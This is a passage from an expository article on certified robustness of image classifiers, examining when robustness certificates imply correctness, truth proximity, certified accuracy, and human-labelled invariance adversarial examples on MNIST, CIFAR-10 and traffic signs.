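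Casadio and colleagues also object to requiring a constant class when a picture is ambiguous. In their example, a network gives a badly written digit a 51% chance of being a 7. A small change that lowers this to 49% flips the answer to 9 and counts as a failure, while one that raises it to 91% passes. They would rather limit how far the scores may move. The choice made a large difference for a small network they trained on ten classes of German traffic signs. For 97% of 200 test images, the scores stayed within the chosen limit throughout the ball, but the labelled class kept the highest score for only 4.5%. The limit was loose, so the 97% isn't impressive in itself, but a reader who sees only "97% robust" could easily think the network almost always keeps giving the right answer.

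### From local robustness to correctness

Diochnos and colleagues note that the prediction-change and error-region definitions agree under initial correctness (the classifier is right at the centre of the ball) and truth proximity (the true class is the same throughout it). With these two premises, the step from a certificate to correctness takes three lines. For any x′ in the ball:

1. h(x′) = h(x), by local robustness.
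2. h(x) = c(x), by initial correctness.
3. c(x) = c(x′), by truth proximity.

So h(x′) = c(x′), and the classifier is right at every point in the ball.

Both premises are necessary. If a classifier is locally robust and correct throughout the ball, it is correct at the centre, which is initial correctness. The true class must also be constant throughout the ball, since it matches a constant output everywhere. Given a certificate, correctness throughout the ball is therefore equivalent to the two premises together.

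The two-input network shows how each premise can fail. At ε = 0.2 it has a valid certificate for "stop" at (0.6, 0.5), and x₁ + x₂ ranges from 0.7 to 1.5 in the box. Here are three possible ground truths for the same network and the same certificate:

| The true class is "stop" when | At the centre | In the rest of the box | The answer "stop" is |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ > 0.4 | stop | stop | right everywhere |
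| x₁ + x₂ > 2 | no stop | no stop | wrong everywhere |
| x₁ + x₂ > 0.8 | stop | no stop near the corner (0.4, 0.3) | wrong in about 3% of the box |

Initial correctness fails for the threshold of 2, and truth proximity fails for the threshold of 0.8. Local robustness fails if the threshold stays at 0.4 and the radius increases to 0.3. Both premises about the truth still hold, but at the corner (0.9, 0.2) the score is 3 × 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.3, so the network wrongly outputs "no stop".

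A fourth possibility is that the true class is "stop" exactly when s is positive. In that case the network is always correct. A sound certifier still cannot issue a certificate at ε = 0.3, because the output changes inside the box, even though it changes exactly where the true class does.

When truth proximity holds, a certificate means that the classifier is either right about every picture in the ball or wrong about every one. If a person can check the photograph at the centre and confirm the "80", they have in effect checked more than 10^2,281 pictures. In a car on the road, nobody makes that check, so the certificate doesn't establish whether the classifier is right or wrong.

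Mangal and colleagues state as a theorem that an input approved by a sound certifier "is not an adversarial example", but they prove only that an attacker limited to ε cannot have changed the prediction. The prediction can still be wrong if the classifier misclassified the original input or the attacker changed the input's true class.

### How far apart the definitions can be

In the examples so far, the definitions disagree about single inputs. Diochnos and colleagues asked how much the definitions can differ on average, using a problem simple enough to solve exactly. An input is a row of n random bits. A monotone conjunction is a rule that outputs "yes" if every bit on a certain list is 1, and "no" otherwise. The ground truth c is one such rule, and the classifier h is another that an algorithm has learned from examples. Distance is the number of changed bits, and robustness is the average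 number of changes needed to produce an error.

If |h| is the number of bits on the classifier's list, its robustness under the prediction-change definition is

|h|/2 + 2^(−|h|).

A random input has on average |h|/2 zeros on the list, and all of them must become 1 for the answer to become "yes". The small extra term comes from the one combination whose answer is already "yes", which needs one change to become "no". With two bits on the list, the combinations 00, 01, 10 and 11 need 2, 1, 1 and 1 changes, an average of 1.25.

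If the learned rule is identical to the ground truth, its robustness under the prediction-change definition is still 1.25, which looks fragile. The error-region definition gives it infinite robustness, because no number of changes can make a perfect classifier wrong.

The opposite mismatch is more worrying for anyone who relies on certificates. Diochnos and colleagues ran a standard learning algorithm, FIND-S, on inputs of 100 bits. It starts with all 100 bits on its list and removes a bit whenever a "yes" example has a 0 in that position. When the true list has 20 bits, only about one random input in a million is a "yes", so the 7,232 training examples almost never include one and the algorithm almost always keeps all 100 bits. It then answers "no" to practically every input, and is wrong only about once in a million inputs because the true answer is nearly always "no" as well.

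An attacker needs about 50 changes to alter this rule's prediction, and the corrupted-instance value is also about 50. The error-region value is only about 10, because a typical input has ten zeros among the 20 bits that matter, and setting them to 1 makes the true answer "yes" while the rule still answers "no". A certifier could therefore correctly certify a typical input for more than 40 changes, although an error lies ten changes away. High accuracy does not prevent this, since the classifier is right about almost every input before the attack.

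The size of the gap depends on the learning algorithm. Diochnos and colleagues also tried an algorithm that, in this setting, keeps at most eight bits on its list, and the three values nearly coincided for true lists of 20 bits or more. They also accept that the definitions agree for images if the classifier is right about the original and the changed image still looks the same to a person. Their example shows that someone has to check truth proximity for each kind of data and each radius, because neither the certificate nor high accuracy implies it. The example doesn't show that image certificates are misleading.

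They also prove a result that holds for any classifier on random bits. With inputs of 10,000 bits and an error rate of 1%, changing about 117 bits is enough to turn at least half of all inputs into misclassified ones. A constant classifier has valid certificates for 117 changes at every input. But if it errs on 1% of inputs, then for no more than about half of all inputs can it be right on everything within 117 changes. Mahloujifar and colleagues extend the result, with weaker constants, to many other distributions that share a geometric property called concentration. They leave open whether photographs have that property, so the result gives no figure for traffic signs.

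### Certified accuracy

Researchers can check initial correctness on images that already have labels. They usually report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier gets right and that also pass the certifier at ε. Suppose an invented sign classifier has these results on 10,000 test images:

| | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 7,800 | 200 | 8,000 |
| Not certified | 1,700 | 300 | 2,000 |
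| Total | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |

The classifier's accuracy is 95%, and its certified accuracy is 78%. It has certificates for 80% of the images, and 97.5% of its certified answers (7,800 of 8,000) are correct. A report could present any of these four numbers as evidence of "certified" performance, but only the 78% measures the share of all images that are both classified correctly and certified.

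The 200 images in the top row have valid certificates for wrong answers. If the car abstains whenever an image has no certificate, it avoids the 300 uncertified errors but still makes these 200. Identifying them requires comparing the classifier's answers with the labels.

Certified accuracy can identify a classifier that is robust but usually wrong, which certificates alone cannot do. If 5% of the test images are stop signs, a classifier that always answers "stop" is certified on every image but has a certified accuracy of 5%. Certified accuracy also distinguishes the original classifier from the other 42 of the 43 versions with shifted names. Each of the 8,000 certified images is classified correctly by exactly one version, and the original is correct on 7,800 of them. The other 42 share the remaining 200, so none of them can have a certified accuracy above 2%.

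The 1,700 correct images without a certificate may or may not be robust. Brau and colleagues distinguish robust accuracy, the probability that the classifier is both right and robust, from certified accuracy, which is a lower bound because an incomplete certifier misses some robust images. On this test set, robust accuracy lies between 78% and 95%. Attacks can lower the upper bound. If an attack within ε changes the answer for 900 of the 1,700 images, at most 800 of them are robust, so robust accuracy is between 78% and 86%. The range also depends on the radius ε. At a radius of zero, every image is trivially robust and robust accuracy equals ordinary accuracy, so readers need to know the radius to interpret a figure like 78%.

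Certified accuracy checks initial correctness but assumes truth proximity, because the labels belong to the original test images. Mangal and colleagues prove that a classifier's accuracy under any attack within ε can't fall below its certified accuracy, with both averaged over the whole distribution of inputs. They explicitly assume that the true class is constant in the ball around every input that can occur, and that inputs with different true classes lie at least 2ε apart. One step of the proof replaces the true class of the attacked image with that of the original, which only truth proximity allows.

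In the invented test, suppose the true class changes somewhere inside 100 of the 7,800 correct and certified balls. An attacker can move those 100 images to points where the unchanged answer is wrong, so the guaranteed accuracy under attack on this test set is 77%. The reported certified accuracy would still be 78%, even though the certifier has made no mistake.

### Tracking

Even an answer that is right throughout the ball may depend little on the sign. The philosopher Robert Nozick proposed in 1981 that to know something is to track it. A person who knows that p has a true belief that p and meets two conditions: the person would not believe p if it were false (sensitivity), and would believe p if it were true (adherence). Barrington explains that sensitivity concerns the closest possible situations in which p is false, and adherence concerns the nearby ones in which p is true.

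These conditions can be applied to a classifier without assuming that it has beliefs. They require it to output "stop" if there is a stop sign in front of the camera, and not to output "stop" if there is none. A certificate about pixel changes does not establish that the classifier meets either condition.

A certificate for "stop" can't establish sensitivity, which means that the output would change if the sign were gone. Suppose the road authority removes the sign and the camera records a grey wall in its place. A red pixel with the values (180, 30, 40) might become (128, 128, 128). Its green value has changed by 98 steps, more than thirty times the allowed change at ε = 3, so the new picture lies far outside the ball. Truth proximity, the premise that turns a certificate into a proof of correctness, requires the true class to be "stop" throughout the ball. If it holds, every picture without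 the sign lies outside the ball, and the certificate covers no case that could test sensitivity. If it fails, the certificate proves that the output is still "stop" for some picture whose true class is something else, which is evidence against sensitivity.

A certificate establishes a small part of adherence. If the output at x is "stop", it stays "stop" when sensor noise changes each pixel by up to three steps. But the nearby situations with a stop sign also include a slightly brighter day and a camera half a metre closer. If the picture becomes 2% brighter, a pixel value of 200 rises to 204, which puts the image outside the ε = 3 ball. If the output at x is "30", the certificate proves that adherence fails throughout the part of the ball where the true class is "stop".

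The constant "stop" classifier shows that adherence can hold without sensitivity. It satisfies adherence in every situation because it never misses a stop sign, but it fails sensitivity in every situation because it also outputs "stop" for a bare wall.

A classifier can fail less extremely by responding to something that usually accompanies the object. Mangal and colleagues describe a model that labels pictures "dog" when it detects a tennis ball, so it mislabels a cat with a ball. They use the example to explain conceptual soundness, which means relying on features that people would accept as reasons for the answer. They argue that this requires robustness, because an adversarial perturbation changes the output without meaning anything to a person. The argument is convincing where the true class is the same everywhere within ε of the input, but even a perfect classifier must change its answer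 near a real boundary between classes. Robustness is also not sufficient, because a tennis ball covers many pixels and a model could detect it so reliably that no change within ε alters the output. The model would then have valid certificates for "dog" on pictures of cats with tennis balls.

*Knowledge as Fact-Tracking True Belief* proposes a version of tracking in which the reasons for a belief must be sensitive to the fact that makes it true, so that they would be absent if the belief were false. A classifier that answers "dog" because it detects a tennis ball fails this requirement even when the answer is right, since the ball can be there without a dog. A local robustness proof doesn't rule this out, because it covers only the output and doesn't establish which features produced it.

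Tracking is a disputed account of knowledge. In an encyclopedia entry on Nozick's *Philosophical Explanations*, Wolff (1998) reports the objection that someone could know "p and q" without knowing q. For a sign detector, let p be "there is a sign here" and q be "it is not a picture of a sign on the back of a bus". The closest situation in which "p and q" is false may be a bare pole, where the detector correctly outputs nothing. But if q is false, the detector is looking at a picture on a bus and still outputs "stop". Many philosophers take this as a reason to reject Nozick's definition of knowledge. For engineers, it is a warning that a detector can pass the test for the most likely kind of absence and fail for a rarer one.

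Despite the objection, the two conditions are just as useful as requirements for a detector, and engineers can test them directly. They can photograph the same junction with the sign in place, with the sign covered and with a different sign on the pole, and compare the classifier's outputs. A labelled test set already does part of this, since the classifier could wrongly answer "stop" to any photograph of another sign. It is weaker evidence than the matched photographs because the background usually changes along with the sign, and the classifier may be responding to the background.

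## Whether the true class stays the same inside the ball

If a certificate guarantees the output "80" throughout the ball, the classifier is right throughout the ball only if every picture in it still shows an 80 sign. This premise, called truth proximity, is about signs and the people who read them, so analysing the network cannot prove it. Some researchers have measured how far apart differently labelled images lie, and others have tried to change what a picture shows while keeping it inside the ball.

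### Distances between differently labelled images

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) examined whether robust classifiers have to be less accurate. One possible reason was that images of different classes lie too close together. They therefore measured the ℓ∞ distance from every training and test image to the nearest training image with a different label. The table gives the smallest distances they found, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The last column is half the training distance.

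| Dataset | Usual radius ε | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training | Half the training distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, ten classes) | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.106 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet (larger photographs) | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.090 |

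The SVHN training set contained one picture twice with different labels, and one very noisy picture. Yang and colleagues removed these three of the 73,257 images to get the figure of 0.094. Restricted ImageNet also had a handful of duplicates and noisy images.

In all four datasets, the smallest distance between differently labelled images is more than twice the usual radius, so their balls don't overlap. This supports one assumption in Mangal and colleagues' theorem about accuracy under attack, that inputs with different true classes lie at least 2ε apart. A differently labelled image inside a ball would have refuted truth proximity, but the datasets contain no such image apart from the ones removed.

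The measurement can't confirm that the true class stays the same throughout a ball, because almost none of the pictures in the ball have been taken or labelled. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured samples, not the full range of images that could occur. They also prove that if classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier gives each image's label to every point in the ball of radius r around it. This classifier assigns each point to the nearest class. But the proof counts an answer as right if it matches the original image's label, so it leaves open whether that label is correct for the other pictures in the ball.

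The distances between differently labelled images give an upper limit on the safe radius. The two closest differently labelled training digits in MNIST are 0.737 apart, so the picture halfway between them is about 0.369 from each. That picture can't belong to both classes, so at ε = 0.4 truth proximity fails for at least one of the two digits. The same argument gives limits of about 27 steps on the 0–255 scale for CIFAR-10 and 12 for SVHN. The true limit may be much lower, since the shortest route to another class need not lead towards any image in the dataset.

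The ℓ∞ distances are also large because two different photographs, whatever their classes, nearly always differ a lot in at least one pixel. Park, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Feature Alignment*, found that images of the same class can be 1.0 apart, the largest distance possible. When they classified each test image by its nearest training image in ℓ∞ distance, they misclassified 21% of MNIST digits and 82% of CIFAR-10 images, where guessing would misclassify 90%. (They label these numbers "accuracy" in their table but treat them as error rates in the text, which is the only plausible reading.) On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the smallest distance between differently labelled training images was 0.067, barely more than twice the common radius of 8/255.

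### Changing the digit inside a certified ball

The most direct test of truth proximity is to try to break it. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, did this with MNIST digits. They looked for invariance adversarial examples. Starting from a picture x that the classifier F gets right, such an example is a changed picture x′ with

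- F(x′) = F(x), so the output stays the same,
- F*(x′) ≠ F*(x), so the true class changes, and people can still assign a class to x′,
- ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, so x′ lies in the ball.

Without the limit on distance, an attacker could replace an 8 with an image of another digit that the classifier already mistakes for an 8. The definition also leaves out images that people can no longer read, although truth proximity fails for those too.

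Tramèr and colleagues made the examples without a classifier, because human labels are expensive and they wanted to test many classifiers on the same pictures. Their program took a test digit and a training digit of another class, for example a 7 or a 4 if the original was a 1. It rotated, shifted, sheared and resized the training digit to fit the original as closely as possible. It then moved every pixel of the original towards the fitted digit by at most ε. One of the researchers also altered 50 random test digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the same limit.

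A second program limited how many pixels could change but let each change by any amount. It compared the original with a fitted digit of another class, grouped the differing pixels into patches and tried combinations of patches. It then selected the most convincing result using a generative network trained to score how typical a picture is of a class. The successful examples changed an average of 26 of the 784 pixels.

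Forty people each classified 100 digits, half of which were unaltered. Tramèr and colleagues counted a picture's class as changed if at least 70% of the people who saw it gave it the same new label.

| Allowed change | Made by | Pictures with a new label |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% |
| 0.3 per pixel | Program | 21% |
| 0.3 per pixel | Hand | 26% |
| 0.4 per pixel | Program | 37% |
| 0.4 per pixel | Hand | 88% |
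| Few pixels, any amount | Program | 55% |

Everyone agreed on the label for 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, so careless labelling doesn't explain the changes. The gap between 37% and 88% comes from the attacker's skill. So when a program rarely changes the class, that is weak evidence that the class can't change.

Tramèr and colleagues then tested a published classifier with certificates for ε = 0.4. Its certified accuracy was 87%, measured as usual against the labels of the original digits. On the 100 pictures from the program, it returned the original label 96% of the time. It agreed with the people on only 63% of those pictures (the paper's introduction gives 60%) and on 12% of the 50 hand-made ones, where guessing among ten digits would give about 10%.

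A classifier that never responded to the changes would agree with people only on the pictures that people still gave the original label, roughly 63% of the program's pictures and 12% of the hand-made ones. The certified classifier had the same agreement rates. If the 50 digits were typical, at least three-quarters of them had both a valid certificate for the original label and a picture inside the ball that people read as another digit. The proof is correct, but it doesn't establish 87% accuracy under attack at this radius.

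Other robust classifiers had the same problem. Tramèr and colleagues tested several on only the pictures from the 0.4 program that people had relabelled. An ordinary network matched the new labels on 51% of them. A network trained on adversarial examples with changes of up to 0.3 matched on 16%. Binary-ABS, a model that first turns every pixel fully black or white, matched on 8%, although it had kept 60% accuracy under ordinary attacks of the same size. They also trained a series of networks with different training radii, and agreement with people's labels fell as the radius grew.

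### How a classifier can be too robust

A network can be accurate on test digits and still ignore changes that turn one digit into another. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the same study, gives a simple example. Most MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1, so if a classifier first rounds each pixel to 0 or 1, changing pixels by up to 0.4 rarely affects the rounded image. But within that limit, an attacker can draw new strokes in dark grey and fade old ones to light grey. People can see the new strokes, but rounding removes them, so a "1" and the "4" made by adding grey strokes to it become the same image.

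Tramèr and colleagues use a small model to explain why ordinary testing misses this. Leaving aside some noisy numbers that don't matter here, each input contains a number x₁, which is +½ for one class and −½ for the other, and a number x₂, which is +1 or −1. The true class depends only on x₁. In the world at large, x₂ is almost unrelated to the class, matching it, say, 50.5% of the time. Datasets are more uniform than the world because their makers centre the objects and discard odd cases, so suppose x₂ matches the class 99% of the time in the dataset.

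A classifier that outputs the sign of x₂ is then right on 99% of the dataset. No change smaller than 1 can flip that sign, so its certified accuracy at ε = 0.99 is also 99%. But a change of slightly more than ½ to x₁ flips the true class, so every certified ball contains inputs of the other class. No test on the dataset would reveal this. Tramèr and colleagues call x₂ an overly robust feature. Their example from MNIST is the number of pixels brighter than ½, which predicts the digit 8 fairly well in the dataset and remains predictive under changes of 0.4, though it has little to do with being an 8.

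If the dataset has too little variation, adding more should help. Tramèr and colleagues trained networks on digits that an attacker could first rotate and shift slightly and then change pixel by pixel. High robustness at large radii became harder to achieve, as expected if balls of that size contain other digits. The networks also agreed with people more often on the relabelled pictures, though those trained against large changes still did worse than an ordinary network.

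Jacobsen and colleagues also show that an accurate classifier can make two opposite kinds of error because it ignores a few coordinates. In their example, each point lies on one of two spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. The classifier estimates a point's distance from the centre but ignores ten coordinates, and it is right on nearly all random points. An attacker can move a point along the outer sphere into the ignored coordinates, so that the classifier wrongly places it on the inner one. An attacker can also move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one along the ignored coordinates without changing the output. This second attack may need a distance of √(1.3² − 1²), about 0.83, which is well beyond the radius that a sound certifier could approve for this classifier, so the example isn't a case of a misleading certificate.

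### Why a better distance is hard to find

The trouble comes partly from measuring distance pixel by pixel. Suppose a distant traffic light covers a single pixel of a 30-by-30 photograph and changes from red (220, 40, 40) to green (40, 220, 40). On the 0–1 scale, the ℓ2 distance between the two photographs is 1.0. Adding 10 to every color value in the original photograph brightens it without changing the true class, but moves it an ℓ2 distance of 2.0. A ball around the original that is large enough to include the brightened photograph therefore also includes the one with the green light.

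Tramèr and colleagues make the same point with ImageNet photographs. They pasted a pineapple over a goldfinch, then added random noise of the same ℓ2 size to the original photograph and found that the noise was invisible. They expect this problem in any dataset with small objects, because covering a small object takes only a small ℓ2 change.

Tramèr and colleagues prove that designing a distance without this flaw is as hard as building a perfect classifier. They call a distance aligned with the true classes if every picture is closer to all pictures of its own class than to any picture of another class. Given an aligned distance and one labelled photograph of each of the 43 traffic signs, anyone can classify a new photograph correctly by giving it the label of the nearest of the 43, which by definition belongs to the same class. Conversely, anyone with a perfect classifier can define the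 distance between two pictures as 0 if the classifier gives them the same class and 1 otherwise, and that distance is aligned.

With a misaligned distance, for some pictures no certified radius is right. Let ε* be the size of the smallest change that gives a picture a new true class. If the radius is larger than ε*, the ball contains a picture of another class. If it is smaller, the ball leaves out some changes that keep the true class the same, and the certificate doesn't protect against errors on them.

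Only the larger radius violates truth proximity. A certificate with a small radius can be good evidence of correctness without covering every harmless change, so the lemma is not an argument against small balls. It does rule out the easy repair of replacing ℓ∞ or ℓ2 with a formula that captures what people see, then certifying against every change people would overlook, because anyone who had that formula would no longer need the network.

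### Smaller radii and natural photographs

Defenders of certificates can reasonably reply that the MNIST results may not apply to smaller radii or to photographs. A change of 0.4 is 102 steps on the 0–255 scale, about thirteen times the common CIFAR-10 radius of 8 steps. MNIST digits are also nearly black and white, so a network can remove large changes by rounding each pixel to black or white, which would ruin a photograph. Even on MNIST, reducing the radius from 0.4 to 0.3 cut the success rate of hand-made changes from 88% to 26%, and Yang and colleagues list 0.1 as the usual radius.

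Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because in 2020 it was the only image dataset on which anyone could train classifiers that withstood large changes. They report that even networks trained for radii below 0.1 did worse than an ordinary network on their pictures. This is a drawback of robust training, but it doesn't undermine certificates at 0.1, because the pictures had changes of 0.3 or more and so lay far outside the smaller balls.

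For natural photographs, Tramèr and colleagues relied on other groups' findings. One group made a cat look like a shower curtain with a change of 16 steps. Others reliably fooled human labellers on CIFAR-10 with 25 steps, or blended one CIFAR-10 class into another with 32. These changes are two to four times the usual radius of 8 steps, so they don't show what happens at that radius.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, have the best evidence at exactly that radius. They trained a network that kept 74% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a strong combination of attacks, and showed people the attacked pictures it misclassified. From this small study they estimate that about 10% of all attacked pictures no longer fit their original label. One picture of a horse, for instance, no longer looked like a horse to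 people. Extrapolating from networks of different sizes, they also predict that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%, however much computing power goes into training.

These pictures violate truth proximity at a radius that many researchers treat as harmless. They aren't invariance adversarial examples, though, because the attack was designed to find pictures that changed the network's output. Such an attack finds nothing in a certified ball, so it can't show whether the true class changes there.

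If the true class changes within 8 steps of 10% of the test images, then even a perfect classifier isn't locally robust at those images, and its certified accuracy at this radius can't exceed 90%. A network with a certified accuracy of 95% would have certificates for at least 5% of the test images even though their true class changes inside the ball. The network with 74% accuracy under attack was the best of its time and still well below that level, but a future record could be a sign of this problem.

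How easily an attack fools people also depends on the network it was designed to fool. Bartoldson and colleagues cite a study in which small ℓ2 changes to ImageNet photographs fooled people, and fooled them more easily if the attacked network was robust. Changes that fool an ordinary network usually fool only people who have little time to look. An attack on a robust network apparently has to alter features that people also rely on, so robust networks are useful for finding failures of truth proximity.

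*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) looked for the largest changes to an image that leave the network's answer the same. On CIFAR-10, the images turned into coloured noise, but the network still gave the original label with almost 100% confidence. A second network, trained separately, recognised only 48.5% of them. Five human volunteers also did much worse than the first network. Neither adversarial training nor randomized smoothing prevented the effect.

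Borji's pictures lie far outside any certified ball. Their ℓ2 distance from the original was about 16, while no picture in the 8-step box around a CIFAR-10 image is more than 1.8 away. The original class also disappears without another replacing it, a case that Tramèr and colleagues' definition excludes. Random noise of the same size made the pictures even harder for the second network to recognise, so a change this large destroys a picture even when it isn't designed to. The experiment shows that an unchanged output is poor evidence that the object is still visible, but it provides little evidence about whether the class changes within 8 steps.

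As of October 2026, no published experiment seems to have repeated the hand-made digit test on a certified classifier of natural photographs. Doing so would require some people to edit photographs inside certified balls and others to label the results.

### Training against both kinds of error

If robust training makes networks ignore changes of class, researchers can try adding examples of such changes to the training set. Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) tried this on MNIST in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*. They produced 500 invariance adversarial examples with Tramèr and colleagues' program and compared the program's own labels with labels chosen by a vote among ten people. They tested the networks on unaltered digits, ordinary adversarial examples with changes of up to 0.3, and hand-made invariance examples.

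| Training | Unaltered digits | Ordinary adversarial examples | Invariance examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered digits only | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Then ordinary adversarial examples | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Then also invariance examples, program's labels | 92.0% | 17.4% | 28.0% |
| Then also invariance examples, human labels | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| Both kinds together, human labels | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

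Training against ordinary attacks lowered accuracy on the invariance examples from 80% to 57.9%, which confirms the conflict that Tramèr and colleagues found. Adding invariance examples afterwards made the network lose much of its earlier robustness. Training on both kinds at once worked better, but still did worse than the best specialist in each column. It was the best choice only when between 43% and 90% of the attacks were invariance attacks.

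The program's labels did serious harm. In the earlier study, people had relabelled only 21% of the program's pictures at a limit of 0.3, so any rule that labels them all without inspecting them will often be wrong. In another run, an ordinary network that continued training on these labels fell to 7.9% accuracy on unaltered digits, which is worse than guessing. Training on the human labels avoided this collapse. 500 wrong labels alone hardly seem enough to explain it, so the run may have had other problems too.

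Rauter and colleagues tested one network design on only 100 pictures for each kind of attack, and they issued no certificates. Their results also varied a lot during training. The joint method reached 87% and 76% after 923 rounds, but they found that point by looking at the results, so an engineer couldn't count on stopping there.

### Images with more than one valid label

Truth proximity assumes that each picture has one true class. Each image in EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, has a single label from a list that includes "highway", "river" and "annual crop". But a highway may cross a river or run through fields, and then the choice of label is arbitrary. Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Relaxing Local Robustness*, argue that local robustness is the wrong requirement for such images, because if both labels are acceptable, it doesn't matter much whether an attacker can switch the output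 from one to the other.

They propose certifying a set of classes. A network is top-k robust at x if the same k classes have the highest scores everywhere in the ball, in any order. Suppose the scores for an image are 5.0 for highway, 4.9 for river and 2.0 for forest, and the gap between any two scores can change by at most 1 inside the ball. Highway's score may fall below river's, so no certificate for a single class is possible. But both scores stay above forest's, so the network is top-2 robust and can return the set {highway, river}.

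A network can be robust in the ordinary sense without being top-2 robust. If its scores are 5.0, 2.1 and 2.0, a small change to the input could swap the second and third classes without changing the first. Leino and Fredrikson therefore define relaxed top-K robustness, which requires the network to be top-k robust for at least one k from 1 to K. Affinity robustness also requires all the classes in the certified set to belong to a group that someone has approved in advance. An engineer could allow {highway, river} but forbid {highway, forest}.

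They trained networks for each goal and certified them with Lipschitz bounds at an ℓ2 radius of 0.141. They counted an answer as correct if the certified set included the dataset's label.

| Dataset | Certified answer | Certified accuracy | No certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | One class | 74.9% | 20.4% |
| EuroSAT | Up to three classes | 90.8% | 7.3% |
| EuroSAT | May group a class with highway and river | 79.8% | 17.0% |
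| CIFAR-100 | One class | 28.1% | 64.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Up to five classes | 36.0% | 56.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Classes from one of 20 related groups | 32.3% | 59.9% |

Part of the improvement comes from the task being easier, since a set of three classes is more likely to contain the right one. But the certified sets often made sense. The ordinary network failed to get a certificate for 39% of the highway images, and the network that could return up to three classes got one for 72% of those failures. For a highway beside houses, it returned "highway" and "residential buildings". On CIFAR-100, 78% of the certified answers stayed within one of the dataset's groups of related classes, although nobody had trained that network to do so.

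Correctness can still be derived for sets of labels, and from weaker premises. If the certified set contains an acceptable label for every picture in the ball, the answer is right throughout the ball, even if the best single label changes. But the answer is also less specific. The set {highway, river} can be acceptable on a land-use map, but a car can't do much with the speed limits {30, 80}. Someone who knows the task has to decide which confusions are harmless, and a wrong decision makes the certificate worthless in practice.

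Ambiguous pictures also cause false alarms in verification. Afzal, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, examined counterexamples from the verifier α,β-CROWN. They call a counterexample a false positive if an expert would accept the network's new label. In one counterexample, the label changed from 0 to 6, but the digit looked like both. Since experts can't inspect thousands of pictures, they used a group of other networks instead, 9 for MNIST and 13 for CIFAR-10, and accepted any label that about 30% of the group assigned.

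For one MNIST network at a radius of 0.03, the group rejected 48 of 695 counterexamples as false positives, or 6.9%. A manual check found that 13 of these were real errors and that the group had missed another 44 false positives. The corrected total is 79 false positives out of 695, or 11.4%, although the paper reports 12.86%. For a CIFAR-10 network at the same radius, the manual check raised the share of false positives from 2% to 5.7%.

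A change of 0.03 is far too small to turn a clear 0 into a 6, so these digits must have been ambiguous from the start. Their single labels were therefore arbitrary, and the cases are no evidence that the radius was too large. They also lead to the opposite mistake from the one in Tramèr and colleagues' study, where a certificate covered wrong answers. In these cases, the network fails verification even though all its answers are acceptable.

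Afzal and colleagues conclude that verifiers often can't declare a network trustworthy even when experts would, but this seems rare in their own results. When they set the verifier to ignore changes between labels that the group accepted, the number of proven cases for the MNIST network rose only from 294 to 307, out of 993. For most of the other pictures, the verifier found a different counterexample that was a real error. The modified check also applies the labels accepted for the picture at the centre to the whole ball, so it still depends on truth proximity.

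### Choosing the radius

Researchers often choose ε by convention. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) uses 4/255 for medical images and repeats part of the analysis at 8/255, because that value is common for natural photographs such as CIFAR-10. Following a convention makes results comparable, and the main trends held at both values. But a convention from natural photographs is no evidence that the true class stays the same inside the ball for medical images, where a faint shadow may decide the class.

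Another approach is to measure what people notice. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports an experiment in which people did poorly at spotting small adversarial changes, but recognised altered pictures more than half the time from 4/255 upwards and over 80% of the time at 8/255. It concludes that 8/255 may be too large for an attack that is supposed to go unnoticed. Requiring changes to be invisible is sensible when an attacker has to fool a human operator as well as the network. Truth proximity doesn't require this, because a person can see that a photograph is grainy and still read the 80. But if people can't see any difference, they have no reason to change the label, so a radius below the limit of visibility is a cautious choice wherever human labels define the truth.

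For printed signs, contrast gives a rough upper limit on the radius within which the true class stays the same. Suppose a sign reads "80", and its digits have a pixel value of 100 against a background of 120, as might happen in fog. If each pixel can change by up to 10 steps, an attacker can lower the background to 110 and raise the left-hand strokes of the 8 to 110, so that they vanish. Lowering the remaining strokes to 90 restores the original contrast of 20 steps, and the sign clearly reads "30". Changing pixels by half the contrast is therefore enough to turn an 80 into a 30.

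On a clear day, with digits at 30 and background at 230, the same trick takes 100 steps. The MNIST results fit this rule, since the digits there have a contrast of about 1 and hand-made changes mostly succeeded at 0.4. At 10 and 15 steps, two of the radii that Postovan and Erașcu tried on traffic signs, the trick fails on a clear photograph but works on one where the digits differ from the background by only 20 steps. At 3 steps, it works only if the contrast is 6 steps or less, which makes the sign barely legible to begin with. Since a single radius for a whole dataset doesn't account for these differences, an engineer could instead measure the contrast of each sign and reject certificates whose radius is too large for it.

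This check covers only one way of changing the class, so people should look for other ways too. Repeating the hand-made MNIST test takes little work. Someone who knows the task edits 50 pictures within the proposed radius, and other people label the results. If no label changes, the share of pictures whose label this editor could change is probably below 6%, at 95% confidence. A more skilful editor might succeed more often.

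## From certified test images to inputs not yet seen

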